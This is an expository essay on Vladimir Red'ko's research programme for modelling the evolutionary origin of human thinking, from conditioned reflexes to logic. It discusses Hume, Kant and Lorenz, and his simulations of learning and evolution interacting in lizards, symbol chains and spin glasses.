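# Vladimir Red'ko on modelling cognitive evolution and the evolutionary origin of thinking

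## What question is Red'ko trying to answer?

Vladimir Georgievich Red'ko is a Russian physicist and cyberneticist who studies the origin of human thinking. Since the mid-1990s he has argued that mathematical and computer models of animals, starting with the simplest reflexes, could show how people came to reason logically and why such reasoning leads them to truths about nature. He calls the subject cognitive evolution, meaning the evolution of the abilities that animals, and finally humans, use to gain knowledge of the world.

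Red'ko came to this question from the physics of magnetism. *About Vladimir Red'ko* (1998), a biographical page on Principia Cybernetica, records that he received his first doctorate from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1978 and spent years in Moscow's industrial research institutes working on the theory of magnetic domain walls, the boundaries between differently magnetised regions of a material. In 1979 he turned to how evolution produced highly organised biological information systems, starting with models of its earliest stages. He still worked on magnetism, and his higher doctorate, in 1995, was on neural circuits in magnetic microelectronics, according to his Mathematics Genealogy Project entry, *Vladimir G. Red'ko*. By the late 1990s he was at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics. The author's note to Red'ko (2006), *Каков естественный путь к искусственному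 интеллекту?* ("What is the natural way to artificial intelligence?"), lists him as deputy director for science at the Institute of Optical Neural Technologies, and he later worked at the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis. All three institutes belong to the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Much of the modelling is joint work. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists papers from 2001 to 2023 under *Vladimir G. Red'ko*, written with Mikhail Burtsev (his doctoral student), Danil Prokhorov, Oleg Mosalov, Valentin Nepomnyashchikh, Zarema Sokhova and Alexei Samsonovich, among others. He has done the philosophical writing mostly alone.

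Red'ko's writing on this question starts with a short 1995 conference paper, *Towards the evolutionary biocybernetics*, which proposes a "theory of evolutionary origin of human logic". The theory would be built from models of what he calls the "intellectual inventions" of evolution and of the transitions between them. The paper included a chart of these inventions with rough "authors" and "priority dates". In 2006 Red'ko listed some of them: the unconditioned reflex, habituation (the fading of a response to a stimulus that turns out not to matter), the conditioned reflex, chains of reflexes and, finally, logic.

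In 2000 he presented the proposal to philosophers of science in the journal *Foundations of Science*, where he asked more broadly why and how animals' cognitive abilities arose. The fullest and liveliest statement is an essay, Red'ko (2004), in *Пролегомены к теории происхождения мышления* ("Prolegomena to a theory of the origin of thinking"). He wrote it in 2002, right after a conference round table in Moscow ran out of time, but kept it out of the proceedings because he thought it was close to a provocation. Two years later he decided the ideas were still relevant and published the text, updating only some references.

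Red'ko then included versions of the argument in his books. *Evolution, Neural Networks, Intelligence* appeared in 2005. According to its contents page, the seventh edition, Red'ko (2011), in *Эволюция, нейронные сети, интеллект*, opens with a section on the way to a theory of the origin of thinking, followed by chapters on prebiological evolution, genetic algorithms and neural networks. Red'ko (2010), in *Моделирование когнитивной эволюции* ("Modelling cognitive evolution"), restates the problem and proposes a research plan. In 2018 the Moscow publisher KRASAND/URSS published his book devoted wholly to the subject, *Modeling of Cognitive Evolution. Toward the Theory of Evolutionary Origin of Human Thinking*. Its subtitle closely follows the 1995 proposal, except that "thinking" replaces "logic". Red'ko and Sokhova refer to the book for approaches to such modelling in the slides of a later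 talk, *Multilevel cognitive processes*.

### The physicist and the equation

Red'ko's example is a physicist who describes a phenomenon by a differential equation, then integrates the equation to obtain the phenomenon's characteristics. He doesn't specify an equation, but a stone dropped from rest can serve as an illustration. Its speed *v* grows at a constant rate *g*, so the equation is d*v*/d*t* = *g*. Integrating once gives *v* = *gt*, and integrating again gives the distance fallen, *gt*²/2. Arriving at the first equation required observing falling bodies. The other two formulas follow from it by mathematics alone, yet a stone that has been falling for two seconds is about twenty metres down, as the last formula predicts (ignoring air resistance). Red'ko says that the step from equation to solution is purely deductive, and that applying it to a physical phenomenon needs a proof, because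 it is not evident that physical objects obey the rules of human logic.

Later versions replace the physicist with a mathematician, who builds theories without any contact with the outside world. Red'ko suggests a quiet study, a sofa or an isolation cell as the setting. The question is why the results should hold for real nature. In 2010 Red'ko called this the "key problem" and asked more generally why the logic of human thinking is applicable to the cognition of nature. In the slides for an undated talk, *На пути к исследованию когнитивной эволюции* ("Towards the study of cognitive evolution"), he shortened the question to "Why is mathematics applicable to physics?"

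These are not quite the same question, but Red'ko doesn't insist on the differences. In the essay he writes that "thinking", "intellect" and "logic" would serve him about equally well and that he will take them intuitively for now. This looseness leaves the narrowest version of the question open to a quick reply from a logician. A valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so if the equation is true of the stone, the solution is too, and only the equation could be wrong. Red'ko had an answer to this from the start. He wrote in 1995 that mathematical logic shows what the rules are and how to use them correctly, whereas he wants to know why the rules are as they are and why anyone can use them correctly at all.

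That leaves the questions of how living things came to reason by these rules and whether the rules deserve the confidence that scientists place in them. Red'ko treats answering the first question as the way to answer the second, but this step is disputed.

### Hume, Kant and Lorenz

The essay begins a short history of the question with David Hume, who asked in his *Enquiry* of 1748 why people who see that event B constantly follows event A conclude that A causes B. For example, people who repeatedly see a stone grow warm in the sun conclude that sunlight warms stones. (The example is actually Kant's.) In Red'ko's account, Hume searched thoroughly for the basis of this conclusion and found only an inner feeling of habit. Red'ko is impressed that Hume stepped outside human reasoning, looked at it as one more process in the world, and asked where it came from and why it works. Hume was therefore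 questioning whether people can, in principle, know the world.

Immanuel Kant took the doubt seriously, but he was unwilling to give up Newton's physics, which explained a great many phenomena through long mathematical deductions from a few clear assumptions. So in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he set out to establish how knowledge works. Red'ko, using a physicist's term, calls his method "the approximation of the fixed thinking of an adult human". Kant took the finished mind as given and analysed its operation. He concluded that people bring to experience an a priori system of categories, such as causality, and rules of inference, which is in place before any experience. This led him to claim that the understanding prescribes laws to nature rather than drawing them from it. Red'ko finds this claim quite logical within the approximation, but he objects that the approximation cannot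 reveal where the categories came from, and that Kant thereby avoided the sharpest part of Hume's question. He suspects that Kant would have faced it had he known Darwin's theory, since Kant had already proposed an account of how the Solar System formed.

This is a little unfair to Kant, who did explain why the categories apply. He argued that they apply to nature as people experience it because that experience is possible only through them. His explanation does not extend to things as they are in themselves. Red'ko wrote in 2010 that Kant and Lorenz in effect showed there is no answer without evolution, but Kant did not draw that conclusion.

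It is much closer to the view of Konrad Lorenz, a Nobel laureate and a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour). In his 1941 paper, *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, Lorenz treats the a priori as an organ and asks what a biologist would ask about any organ: what it is for, where it came from, and what natural causes make it possible. A horse's hoof is suited to the ground of the steppe before the horse is born, and a fish's fin is suited to water before the fish hatches, but the fin does not determine the properties of water. In the same way, Lorenz argues, the categories precede each individual's experience and yet fit the world, because the nervous system that produces them evolved in constant interaction with it. They are therefore, in a sense, a posteriori for the species.

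Red'ko adopts this view, and quotes the hoof and the fin in both the essay and the 2010 article. He leaves out a later passage in Lorenz's paper that is a problem for his argument. Lorenz compares the categories' picture of the world to a newspaper photograph, which is satisfactory at a glance but dissolves into dots under a magnifying glass. He says that evolution had to make the categories good enough for survival, and that causality and substance break down in atomic physics. If that is right, selection explains a rough fit between mind and world at the scale of an animal's surroundings, but the physicist in Red'ko's question needs a much closer fit.

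### Did the philosophers miss the question?

Red'ko thinks Lorenz only hinted at how one might approach Hume's problem and was far from solving it. He had also read many articles by later philosophers in *Voprosy Filosofii*, the main Russian philosophy journal, and says he never found the problem put in his form. According to him, these philosophers described the methods of knowledge, tried to formalise them and remarked on how hard this was, but none tried to explain why the methods are applicable in principle. He insists that there is a "drama" here, because one must either doubt everything that science has established by means of human thinking or set about justifying that thinking.

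Red'ko names three authors. Karl Popper, in a paper on evolutionary epistemology (the attempt to understand knowledge as a product of evolution), argued that the human capacity for knowledge results from natural selection. He also argued that science advances by a Darwinian process in which better theories displace worse ones. Red'ko complains that evolutionary epistemologists treat the claim about human capacities as almost trivial and concentrate on the growth of theories. I. P. Merkulov's 1999 book *Cognitive Evolution* discusses the formation of logical thinking, but mostly from hunting tribes to Aristotle. Valentin Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* covers far more, from simple movement through reflexes and association to thinking and culture. Red'ko grants that both books contain very good approaches to the origin of human cognition, and his only objection is that neither author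 posed the question directly.

This is too strong as a claim about philosophy in general. Lorenz posed the question almost in Red'ko's words when he asked why the intellect's "form of function is adapted to the real world". He also gave a direct, if partial, answer to why mathematics applies to things. He compared counting to a dredger that measures out the world in shovelfuls. Two plus two is exactly four for the empty shovel, but no two full shovels are ever equal. The sum therefore holds only approximately for apples or rams, and holds better for millions of them because the differences average out.

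The physicist Eugene Wigner asked a closely related question in his 1960 essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences. He was mainly puzzled that concepts mathematicians had developed for their own reasons appear in the laws of physics, which is a different question from why a deduction holds. But he did touch on the Darwinian explanation, and found it hard to believe that natural selection had brought human reasoning to the perfection it seems to have. Red'ko's essay does not discuss Wigner, and the slides of the undated talk list only Kant and Lorenz as people who had thought about such questions.

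Popper also has a defence. If scientists keep the equations that survive testing and discard the others, it is hardly surprising that the surviving equations fit. But this defence does not explain the step from the equation to its solution, which is what interests Red'ko, so his complaint against Popper stands on that narrower point.

Red'ko is friendlier to Turchin than he seems, since the essay thanks Turchin for discussions that prompted it. By 2010 Red'ko was also citing Turchin's 1987 paper on set theory as a far from trivial attempt to rethink the foundations of mathematics in a context close to cognitive evolution.

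Red'ko's complaint is strongest on method. Lorenz gave a reason to expect some fit between mind and world, but he did not explain the steps by which an animal's expectations could have turned into a proof. Merkulov concedes much of this in his article *Когнитивная эволюция* (which has the same title as his book), where he writes that the criteria and mechanisms of cognitive evolution remain disputed and insufficiently studied. Red'ko has good reason to say that the mechanism was missing, and he proposes to use models to supply it.

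### The terms he works with

In a 2017 abstract, *On the way to the modeling of thinking*, Red'ko and Sokhova define cognitive evolution as the evolution of animal cognitive abilities and add that its result is human thinking as scientists use it. So the theory has to explain scientific reasoning, and an account of how rats learn mazes would be only part of it.

A conditioned reflex is a learned response to a signal that has regularly preceded something important. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell (the conditioned stimulus) comes before meat (the unconditioned stimulus), and after enough pairings the dog salivates at the bell. Red'ko says a link has formed in the dog's memory, according to which the unconditioned stimulus must follow the conditioned one. He sees this link as both Hume's habit of inferring causes and a distant ancestor of logical inference. He suggests looking in the nervous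 system for the physical basis of the animal's "feeling of causality".

An internal model is knowledge stored in an animal or agent that lets it predict what will happen next, or what an action will bring about. Red'ko takes the idea from Turchin. The dog's link between bell and meat is a very small model, and a richer one would be a network of notions such as food, danger and other dogs. He then extends the word to science, where the most general and precise models are the laws of nature, such as the law of gravitation or Maxwell's equations. Red'ko and Sokhova call the internal models of organisms "precursors" of the models that scientists form. The concept lets him connect reflexes to physics, though some of the continuity comes from using the same word for both. A dog's expectation and Maxwell's equations both yield predictions, but only the equations are something anyone can write down,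 manipulate and derive consequences from.

An autonomous agent, or animat (from "animal" and "robot"), is an artificial organism, either a computer program or a robot, that senses its surroundings, acts and adapts. The term comes from the field of adaptive behaviour, which held its first international conference in 1990. Red'ko distinguishes the field's minimum programme, to find the designs that let an animal or robot live in a changing environment, from its maximum programme, to analyse how animal cognition evolved and how human intelligence arose. His own project is the maximum programme. The agents need not have realistic nerve cells. Red'ko compares modelling behaviour rather than neurons to using thermodynamics, which describes heat and pressure as they appear from outside, rather than statistical physics, which derives them from molecules. At least for the early stages, he expects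 to learn more from rules of behaviour than from neurons, because it is very hard to piece together an animal's whole behaviour from how its cells work.

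## How does he get from a conditioned reflex to a logical inference?

Red'ko starts from modus ponens, one of the simplest rules of logic: if A is true, and B follows from A, then B is true. He writes it as

{A, A → B} ⇒ B.

Then he turns to Pavlov's dog, which has learned that the bell (the conditioned stimulus, CS) leads to meat (the unconditioned stimulus, US). When the bell rings again, the dog draws what Red'ko calls, keeping the quotation marks, an elementary "conclusion":

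{CS, CS → US} ⇒ US.

The two lines have the same form, which is Red'ko's main reason for thinking that mathematical logic has traceable evolutionary roots. In the 2004 essay he calls the two inferences "qualitatively analogous", and he repeated the comparison almost unchanged in 2006 and 2010.

Red'ko concedes that a conditioned reflex and a logical inference differ. The mathematician's step is purely deductive, while the dog generalises from experience, which makes its "conclusion" inductive. The arrows also mean different things. Red'ko explained in 2010 that for the mathematician, B is a formal logical consequence of A, whereas the dog has observed and remembered a causal link between two events, one of which comes after the other. (A number divisible by six is even, for example, but these two facts don't occur in sequence.) In both cases, though, one thing follows from another. He cautiously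 conjectures that the simplest deductive rules may have arisen as a generalisation of inductive ones.

The dog first learns by induction that the bell leads to meat, then uses that link when the bell next rings. Only the second step resembles modus ponens. The dog's inability to state the rule it follows is a weak objection to this comparison, because even a logician must at some point move from premises to conclusion without adding the rule as another premise. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that a reasoner who insists on adding it will need a further rule to use the longer list of premises, and so on without end. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, defends a similar view of animals, that they can unreflectively take premises to support a conclusion.

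### When the bell rings and no food comes

The analogy does worse when the prediction fails. As an illustration (this is not one of Red'ko's models), let a number V measure how strongly the dog expects food at the sound of the bell. V starts at 0 and changes after each bell by the rule

V ← V + 0.3(λ − V),

where λ is 1 if food follows and 0 if it does not. Each trial therefore closes three-tenths of the gap between what the dog expected and what happened. Three pairings raise V to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657. If the bell now rings three times without food, V drops to 0.460, 0.322 and about 0.225.

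A reasoner who accepts A and A → B, and then finds that B is false, must give up at least one premise. Either the sound was not the bell, or the bell does not always bring food, and logic alone is not enough to decide which. V involves no such choice. The dog still expects food, only less, and an expectation of 0.225 does not contradict the food's absence. Melis suggests that inference, in both people and animals, aims at an accurate and coherent picture of the world. V does become more accurate, but it cannot become more coherent because it is a single number and coherence requires several beliefs that fit together.

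Red'ko could reply that a falling V shows the dog gradually giving up a premise. That seems fair if the premise is "food usually follows the bell", but then the conclusion is only probable, which matters for the physicist in his original question, who relies on long deductions. Ten pairings would raise V to about 0.97. If strengths multiply as independent probabilities do, a chain of ten links of that strength would leave an expectation of only about 0.75 at the far end, whereas ten applications of modus ponens lose nothing. Conditioning is a plausible ancestor of expectation, but the theory still has to explain how reasoning became reliable over long chains, because that reliability is what makes mathematics so useful in physics.

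### Variables and relations

Another objection is that the dog has only a link between a bell and some meat, whereas modus ponens applies to any statements. Its A and B are variables, and the arrow is a relation between the statements they stand for.

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, used simulations to ask what a brain needs, beyond what most animals have, to reason with relations. They took LISA, an existing neural-network model of reasoning by analogy, and removed abilities from it. Every version kept dynamic binding, the ability to attach a role or property to an object temporarily without changing how the network represents either. LISA does this by timing. To represent that a lion is larger than a monkey, it fires the units for "larger" together with those for "lion", and at a different moment fires the units for "smaller" with those for "monkey".

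Hummel and Heaton then removed one or both of two further abilities. The first was representing a relation as a single fact about two things. To remove it, they replaced "the toy is smaller than the box" with two separate facts, "the toy is small" and "the box is large", and kept all the features the same. The second was structure mapping, which is working out which parts of one situation correspond to which parts of another and remembering the answer. They removed it by setting the model's learning rate for correspondences to zero.

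Each version had to decide from one remembered situation whether an object in a new scene could be used in a certain way. The model succeeded if the unit for that use fired in sync with the right object. The objects' own features did not help, and in all but the easiest task the other features pointed to the wrong answer.

| Version of LISA | Walking on a new table | Putting a toy on a box | Using a stick to get termites | Filling an unfamiliar coffee maker |
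|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding only | solved | failed | failed | failed |
| Binding and relations | solved | solved | failed | failed |
| Binding and mapping | solved | failed | solved | failed |
| Binding, relations and mapping | solved | solved | solved | solved |

These are 16 of the 17 simulations. The remaining one tested a version that had relations in its memory but could not perceive them, as may happen to people with Balint's syndrome, whose brain damage lets them see only one object at a time. This version also failed the toy task.

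Neither ability made up for the lack of the other, so Hummel and Heaton conclude that symbolic thought needs at least both of them in addition to dynamic binding. They suggest that it evolved so late because two mutations had to occur in the same organism. Their example of mapping is close to Red'ko's problem, since a person using *f* = *ma* has to match the parts of a physical situation to *f*, *m* and *a*. If they are right, more conditioning would not have enabled the dog to reason this way.

 

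Hummel and Heaton designed each task to require particular abilities and wrote the features by hand, so their simulations show that the two abilities are separable in this model, but not necessarily in brains. They call their matches between versions of the model and real animals speculative. They also note that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do impressive things without obviously having either ability. Even the weakest version of their model could do more than associate, because it had dynamic binding, which lets a cat treat an unfamiliar table as something to walk on. They cite evidence that rats infer causes in ways that go beyond association, so a real dog may offer Red'ko a better starting point than the reflex does.

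Red'ko partly answers this in the 2004 essay, where he imagines the dog's memory as a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by meaningful links. "Food" connects to "meat" and "bone", and conditioning adds a link labelled "follows" from "bell" to "meat". Such a network contains relations and allows some generalisation. For example, if meat is food, the bell also predicts food. But Red'ko's sketch has no variables, so it cannot express a rule about any A and any B. It has no "not", so two links cannot contradict each other, and one link cannot serve as a premise about another. AI researchers have built richer networks that can do these things, but Red'ko does not explain how a dog's memory would come to resemble them.

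Another possibility is that logic came from people's own actions rather than from regularities they observed. Ivan and Indurkhya (2019), in *On modelling the emergence of logical thinking*, propose to model its emergence on the ideas of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that people abstract logical and mathematical knowledge from what they do. Piaget's example is a boy who counts ten pebbles in a row from left to right, then from right to left, then in a circle, and is astonished to get ten each time. The order and the sum came from what he did with the pebbles. This fits mathematics better than conditioning to a bell does, because a boy who got nine would count again rather than become less sure of getting ten the next time. Piaget's account need not rule out Red'ko's approach, since Red'ko's agents act and can learn what their actions bring about, although the dog in his central example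 only waits for food that someone else delivers.

### The five steps

In 2010 Red'ko set out a research programme meant to lead from the simplest behaviour to the rules of mathematics. It begins with agents that have natural needs for food, reproduction and safety. He and his colleagues had already started to build these agents. In the 2006 version of the programme, Red'ko tied this step to his "Animat Brain" project, a control system made of blocks, each with one neural network to choose an action and another to predict the next situation. By 2010 he required only simple organisms that behave in a reasonably natural and complete way.

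Next, modellers would study how animals went from processing physical signals to using generalised images, or concepts. Red'ko thinks a dog plainly has the concepts "master", "stranger" and "food", which work like words it never pronounces. He expects that natural selection favoured concepts because they save memory and processing time. This step would also address part of the objection about variables, since "stranger" applies to people the dog has never met.

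The third step is forming causal links in memory, as in the conditioned reflex, and the fourth is moving from single links to systems of inference. Here Red'ko asks how well animal logic serves behaviour and how far it resembles human logic. He points to E. E. Vityaev and A. V. Demin, who gave an animat a control system based on a kind of inductive logic and found that it could outperform reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) at foraging. He suggests extending their approach to study the transition from inductive to deductive logic, the part of his conjecture that most needs a model.

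The last step is communication and language. Red'ko asks how animal communication arose, how it led to human language, and how language helped logic to develop. Elsewhere he describes an experiment by Davide Marocco and Stefano Nolfi with four robots, each controlled by a network of five neurons, which had to split equally between two feeding places. Over 2,000 generations of artificial evolution, the robots developed five signals of different loudness and used them to reach this arrangement fairly reliably.

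Red'ko later left language out of the list. In the slides of an undated talk, which cite work from 2012, he gives only four steps, ending with inference, and adds the role of forecasts to the step on causal links. In 2017 Red'ko and Sokhova still called the programme "preliminary". Leaving out language seems a mistake, because words such as "not", "if" and "any" express exactly what the dog's network lacks. Even the longer list has no step for proof, in which people state their premises and check one another's reasoning.

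### Turchin's ladder

For a general account of how one level gives rise to the next, Red'ko looks to Valentin Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition. Several systems join together, and a new system appears that controls them. In the slides on multilevel processes, Red'ko and Sokhova write this as

S′ = C + ΣSᵢ,

where the Sᵢ are the original systems, C is the new control system and S′ is the whole they form. The plus sign stands for joining rather than arithmetic. S′ can then become one of the parts in a further transition, which gives Turchin's ladder:

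- control of position is movement;
- control of movement is irritability, or the simple reflex;
- control of irritability is the complex reflex;
- control of reflexes is associating;
- control of associating is thinking;
- control of thinking is culture.

Turchin compares these transitions to phase transitions in physics, such as freezing. He expects the subsystems to accumulate useful traits just before a transition, and to multiply and develop after it, once something controls them.

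Red'ko and Sokhova apply the formula to their own agents. Each need is an Sᵢ, and C is the mechanism that switches between motivations, which are numbers giving the current strength of each need. C is easy to specify there because it picks the largest number. The step that matters for logic is the control of associating, but neither Turchin's formula nor Red'ko's analogy specifies C for that step. It would have to do something like compare links, combine them and reject one that conflicts with another, without the bell having to ring first. The ladder also fits a little awkwardly with the idea that deduction grew out of induction by generalisation, since on Turchin's account thinking needs a new controller as well as more or better associations.

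### Behaviour first, and evolution optional

Red'ko prefers to model rules of behaviour rather than neurons, partly because of scale, and he defends the choice by comparison with thermodynamics. In 2010 he described NOMAD, a robot from Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute whose simulated brain had 90,000 neurons in 50 regions and 1.4 million connections. It learned to find a hidden platform in a room within 10 to 20 attempts, and some of its neurons came to fire only in particular places, as neurons do in a rat's hippocampus. Red'ko admired the work, but it took a simulated brain of that size to learn one task that a mouse can learn, and he wants an account that covers everything from bacteria to mathematicians.

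The LISA simulations illustrate a drawback of this choice. All four versions solved the walking task at about the same speed, but only one could go on to operate the coffee maker. A model that reproduces an animal's behaviour on an easy task may therefore have the wrong internal organisation to develop into logic. Red'ko needs tasks hard enough to tell one organisation from another, though this does not mean he must model neurons.

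In 2004 he was also willing to leave out evolution. He wrote that it was probably far from necessary to model genotypes, mutations and natural selection. Researchers could instead build separate models of the "intellectual inventions" of different levels, such as the behaviour of a bacterium, a mollusc and a dog, and thread them on a single "evolutionary skewer". He wanted the general scheme of progress first. The plan is practical because nobody could simulate the whole history of animal life, and specialists could work on different inventions separately.

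But a series of finished models would not show how one invention led to another, or that selection favoured each new ability. Red'ko had asked in 1995 for models of the transitions too, and his answer to Kant depends on selection. By 2010 he was stressing that cognitive abilities were useful to animals and that natural selection had preserved them. He has often simulated evolution, using populations of agents that learn during their lives and pass on slightly mutated genotypes.

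## What have his simulations of learning, evolution and needs shown?

### Lizards on a stone

In 2010 Red'ko described a population of simulated "lizards" that both learn and evolve. At each time step a lizard chooses between sitting on a stone and hiding in a burrow. The stone warms and cools in a regular wave, with a full cycle every 20 steps, while the burrow stays close to a fixed temperature T₀. *Models of Cognitive Evolution* (2010), an English conference paper on the same model, gives the reward at each step as

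r = k(T − T₀),

where T is the temperature of the lizard's current place and k is a positive constant. The best strategy is therefore to sit on the stone when it is warmer than T₀ and go into the burrow when it is colder. (The paper describes T₀ as the lizard's optimum body temperature, although by this formula a lizard can never be too hot.) The rewards add up to the lizard's "resource", which measures its success.

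The lizard makes its choices with an adaptive critic, a form of reinforcement learning that here uses two small neural networks. The "model" network predicts the next temperature from the last ten. The "critic" network estimates how much future reward the lizard can expect from a given situation, with each later step counting for nine-tenths as much as the one before.

At every step the model predicts the temperature, and the critic estimates the value of meeting it on the stone and in the burrow. The lizard picks the place with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other place the rest of the time, so it keeps trying both. It then receives its reward and observes the real temperature. The model's connection weights change to reduce its prediction error, and the critic's change to reduce the error

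δ = r + 0.9V′ − V,

where V is the estimated value of the old situation and V′ that of the new one. Suppose V was 2, and the lizard earned 0.5 and reached a situation also valued at 2. Then δ = 0.5 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.3. The old situation was better than the critic had estimated, so its estimate rises a little. Nothing in the program tells the lizard which place it should have chosen.

Each lizard has two sets of connection weights. The first, G, is its inherited genotype and stays the same for life. The second, W, equals G at birth and then changes as the lizard learns. After 1,000 steps, the lizard with the most resource becomes the parent of all ten lizards in the next generation, which inherit its G with small mutations. The evolution is Darwinian because lizards don't pass on what they have learned.

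Red'ko compared learning alone, evolution alone and the two together, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. Combining them gave the highest resource. He followed the single learning lizard for about 3,000 periods of 1,000 steps and the populations of ten for about 300 generations, so the number of lizard lifetimes was roughly equal. The comparison still favours the populations somewhat, because they are scored by their best lizard out of ten.

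He also observed a learned strategy becoming inborn. In the first two generations, the best lizard's resource started to grow only after 200 to 400 steps, once it had learned what to do. The delay then shrank, and by the fifth generation the best lizard had a good strategy from birth. This is genetic assimilation, often called the Baldwin effect after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could contribute to evolution this way. Red'ko stresses that assimilation can take only three to five generations. But that figure is not an average over the 1,000 runs, and the strategy was very simple.

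The lizards replaced an earlier population of simulated stockbrokers, which *Models of Cognitive Evolution* calls "too far from biology". The brokers had the same kind of control system and moved all their capital into or out of shares. Red'ko reported in 2007 that evolution reached the best strategy with or without learning, but learning made it faster. A broker that only learned ended with a resource of 5.4 instead of 6.5, because it held on to its shares through small falls. Assimilation appeared reliably only when generations lasted at least 1,000 steps, long enough for the brokers to learn well.

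One result from the broker simulations is awkward for Red'ko's larger project. In a run with evolution alone, the model network's predictions followed the shape of the price changes but were wrong in size by a factor of about 25, yet the broker still made the right decisions. Red'ko commented that "practice is not the criterion of truth", reversing a well-known Marxist slogan. The best strategy depends only on whether the price will rise or fall, so predicting the size accurately gave no selective advantage. This is much like Lorenz's point that the categories produced by evolution had to be only good enough for survival.

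### Chains of symbols

It was hard to see how learning helped evolution in these models, because the changes were spread over many connection weights. Red'ko therefore built a much simpler model, which he first published in *The Model of Interaction Between Learning and Evolutionary Optimization* (2012) and then analysed in more detail in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014). Further versions followed between 2017 and 2021.

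Red'ko credits two earlier studies. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in a 1987 simulation that learning can guide evolution to an optimum, and Mayley showed in 1997 that strong learning can also hinder evolution. Both studies used crossover, which mixes the genes of two parents. Red'ko left it out so that he could track the whole process with one number, the distance to the optimum.

His population has 100 agents, each with a genotype and a phenotype of 100 zeros and ones. There is one optimal chain, S₀. An agent's phenotype equals its genotype at birth and then goes through two rounds of learning. In each round the agent tries a random value for every symbol and keeps it only if it matches the optimum. The agent's fitness is

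f = exp[−βρ(P_F, S₀)],

where P_F is the final phenotype, ρ counts the symbols in which it differs from the optimum, and β sets the strength of selection. Agents reproduce with a probability proportional to their fitness, and each child receives its parent's genotype with about one mutation.

With β = 1, an agent with five wrong symbols has a fitness of 0.007. If learning reduces them to two, its fitness rises to 0.135 and the agent can expect twenty times as many offspring. The offspring do not inherit the corrections. But the agents that finish closest to the optimum tend to have started closest, so selection among learned phenotypes also moves the genotypes towards the optimum, which is how Red'ko explains genetic assimilation.

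Evolution without learning made no progress in this model because Red'ko adds a small constant, one millionth, to every agent's fitness to represent chance influences from the environment. A random genotype has about 50 wrong symbols, so its fitness before the constant is added is exp(−50), or roughly 10⁻²². That is negligible beside a millionth, so all the agents are almost equally fit. Two rounds of learning cut the errors from 50 to 25 and then to about 12.5, which gives a fitness of about four millionths, just enough for selection to have an effect.

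The failure of unaided evolution depends on the constant and on how selection works. When Red'ko had the program keep exactly the fitter half of the population, evolution alone found the optimum in about 100 generations. He considers such precise selection unnatural, which is reasonable, since survival in nature is partly luck. But his learning rule is also unnatural, because the program checks each symbol separately against the right answer, and few animals get such detailed feedback. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism found out only whether the whole combination was right.

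### When learning hides the genes

Learning this strong later becomes an obstacle to evolution. If two agents have genotypes with five and three wrong symbols, and both learn to correct every error, they are equally fit and selection no longer favours the better genotype. This is called the hiding effect. In Red'ko's simulations, the genotypes stopped improving with about 6.2 wrong symbols left.

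Learning weakens selection against inherited errors. A wrong symbol has a one-in-four chance of surviving both rounds of learning, so one extra inherited error lowers an agent's expected fitness by only about 16%, compared with 63% without learning (calculated ignoring the small constant). Mutation keeps adding errors, and selection this weak cannot remove the last few. When Red'ko halved the probability of trying a new value, the genotypes improved more slowly but got down to about 1.4 errors. When he switched learning off after 1,000 generations, the population reached the optimal genotype.

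The third effect comes from learning load, the fitness an agent loses by learning, which Mayley had also studied. Red'ko multiplies an agent's fitness by exp(−αd), where d is the number of symbols the agent changed during its life and α sets how much each change lowers fitness. With α = β = 1, and again ignoring the constant, the two genotypes compare as follows.

| | Fitness with five inherited errors | Fitness with three inherited errors |
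|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| Learning corrects every error at no cost | 1 | 1 |
| Learning corrects every error, with load | 0.007 | 0.050 |

Red'ko found that with the load, the hiding effect disappeared and selection favoured the better genotype again. The population reached the optimal genotype in about 100 generations. He concludes that the load greatly accelerates evolution.

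This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the first and last rows of the table would match for any pair of genotypes. In this model learning never makes a correct symbol wrong, so the errors an agent corrects and the errors it has left always add up to the errors it inherited. When α and β are equal, as they were in the simulations, the learning load cancels the benefit of learning, and fitness depends on the genotype alone. Red'ko also ran a version without the constant, in which the cancellation is complete, and got nearly the same curve. His estimate for evolution without either learning or the constant is also about 100 generations. The load thus speeds up evolution mainly by undoing the effect of learning. Setting α smaller than β would leave some benefit from learning and better test whether learning still helps evolution when it carries a load.

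### Harder problems

*Modeling the effects of interaction between learning and evolution* (Red'ko, 2020) moves from a single optimum, the easiest case, to many fitness maxima, and demonstrates assimilation, hiding and the load effect there too. *Spin Glass Energy Minimization through Learning and Evolution* (Red'ko, 2020) uses a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Each symbol represents a small magnet, or spin, pointing up or down. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. Usually no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair, and there are a great many local minima of the total energy. An agent is fitter if learning brings it to a lower energy. In their later slides, Red'ko and Sokhova report all three effects for spin glasses as well.

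When Red'ko gave the agents NK networks instead, he found only the hiding effect. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced these networks as models of gene regulation. Each network has N logic elements, each with K inputs from other elements, and both the connections and the logic rules are random. From any starting state, the network eventually settles into an attractor, which is either a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Red'ko set an agent's fitness to exp(βM), where M is the number of attractors its network has after learning.

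Red'ko argues that assimilation and the load effect need a strong correlation between genotype and phenotype, which exists in simple chains but not in NK networks. Hiding doesn't need this correlation, because it occurs whenever learning finds a good phenotype regardless of the genotype. The word "correlation" is slightly puzzling, since the phenotype starts out identical to the genotype in all these models. He may mean that similar networks can behave very differently.

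If two network elements each copy the other's last output, the states 00 and 11 stay as they are and 01 and 10 alternate, so the network has three attractors. If one element reverses the value instead of copying it, the network cycles through all four states and has only one attractor. In a chain of symbols, by contrast, one change adds or removes exactly one error. If a small change to a network can alter fitness this much, a genotype close to a successful learned phenotype may not be fit itself.

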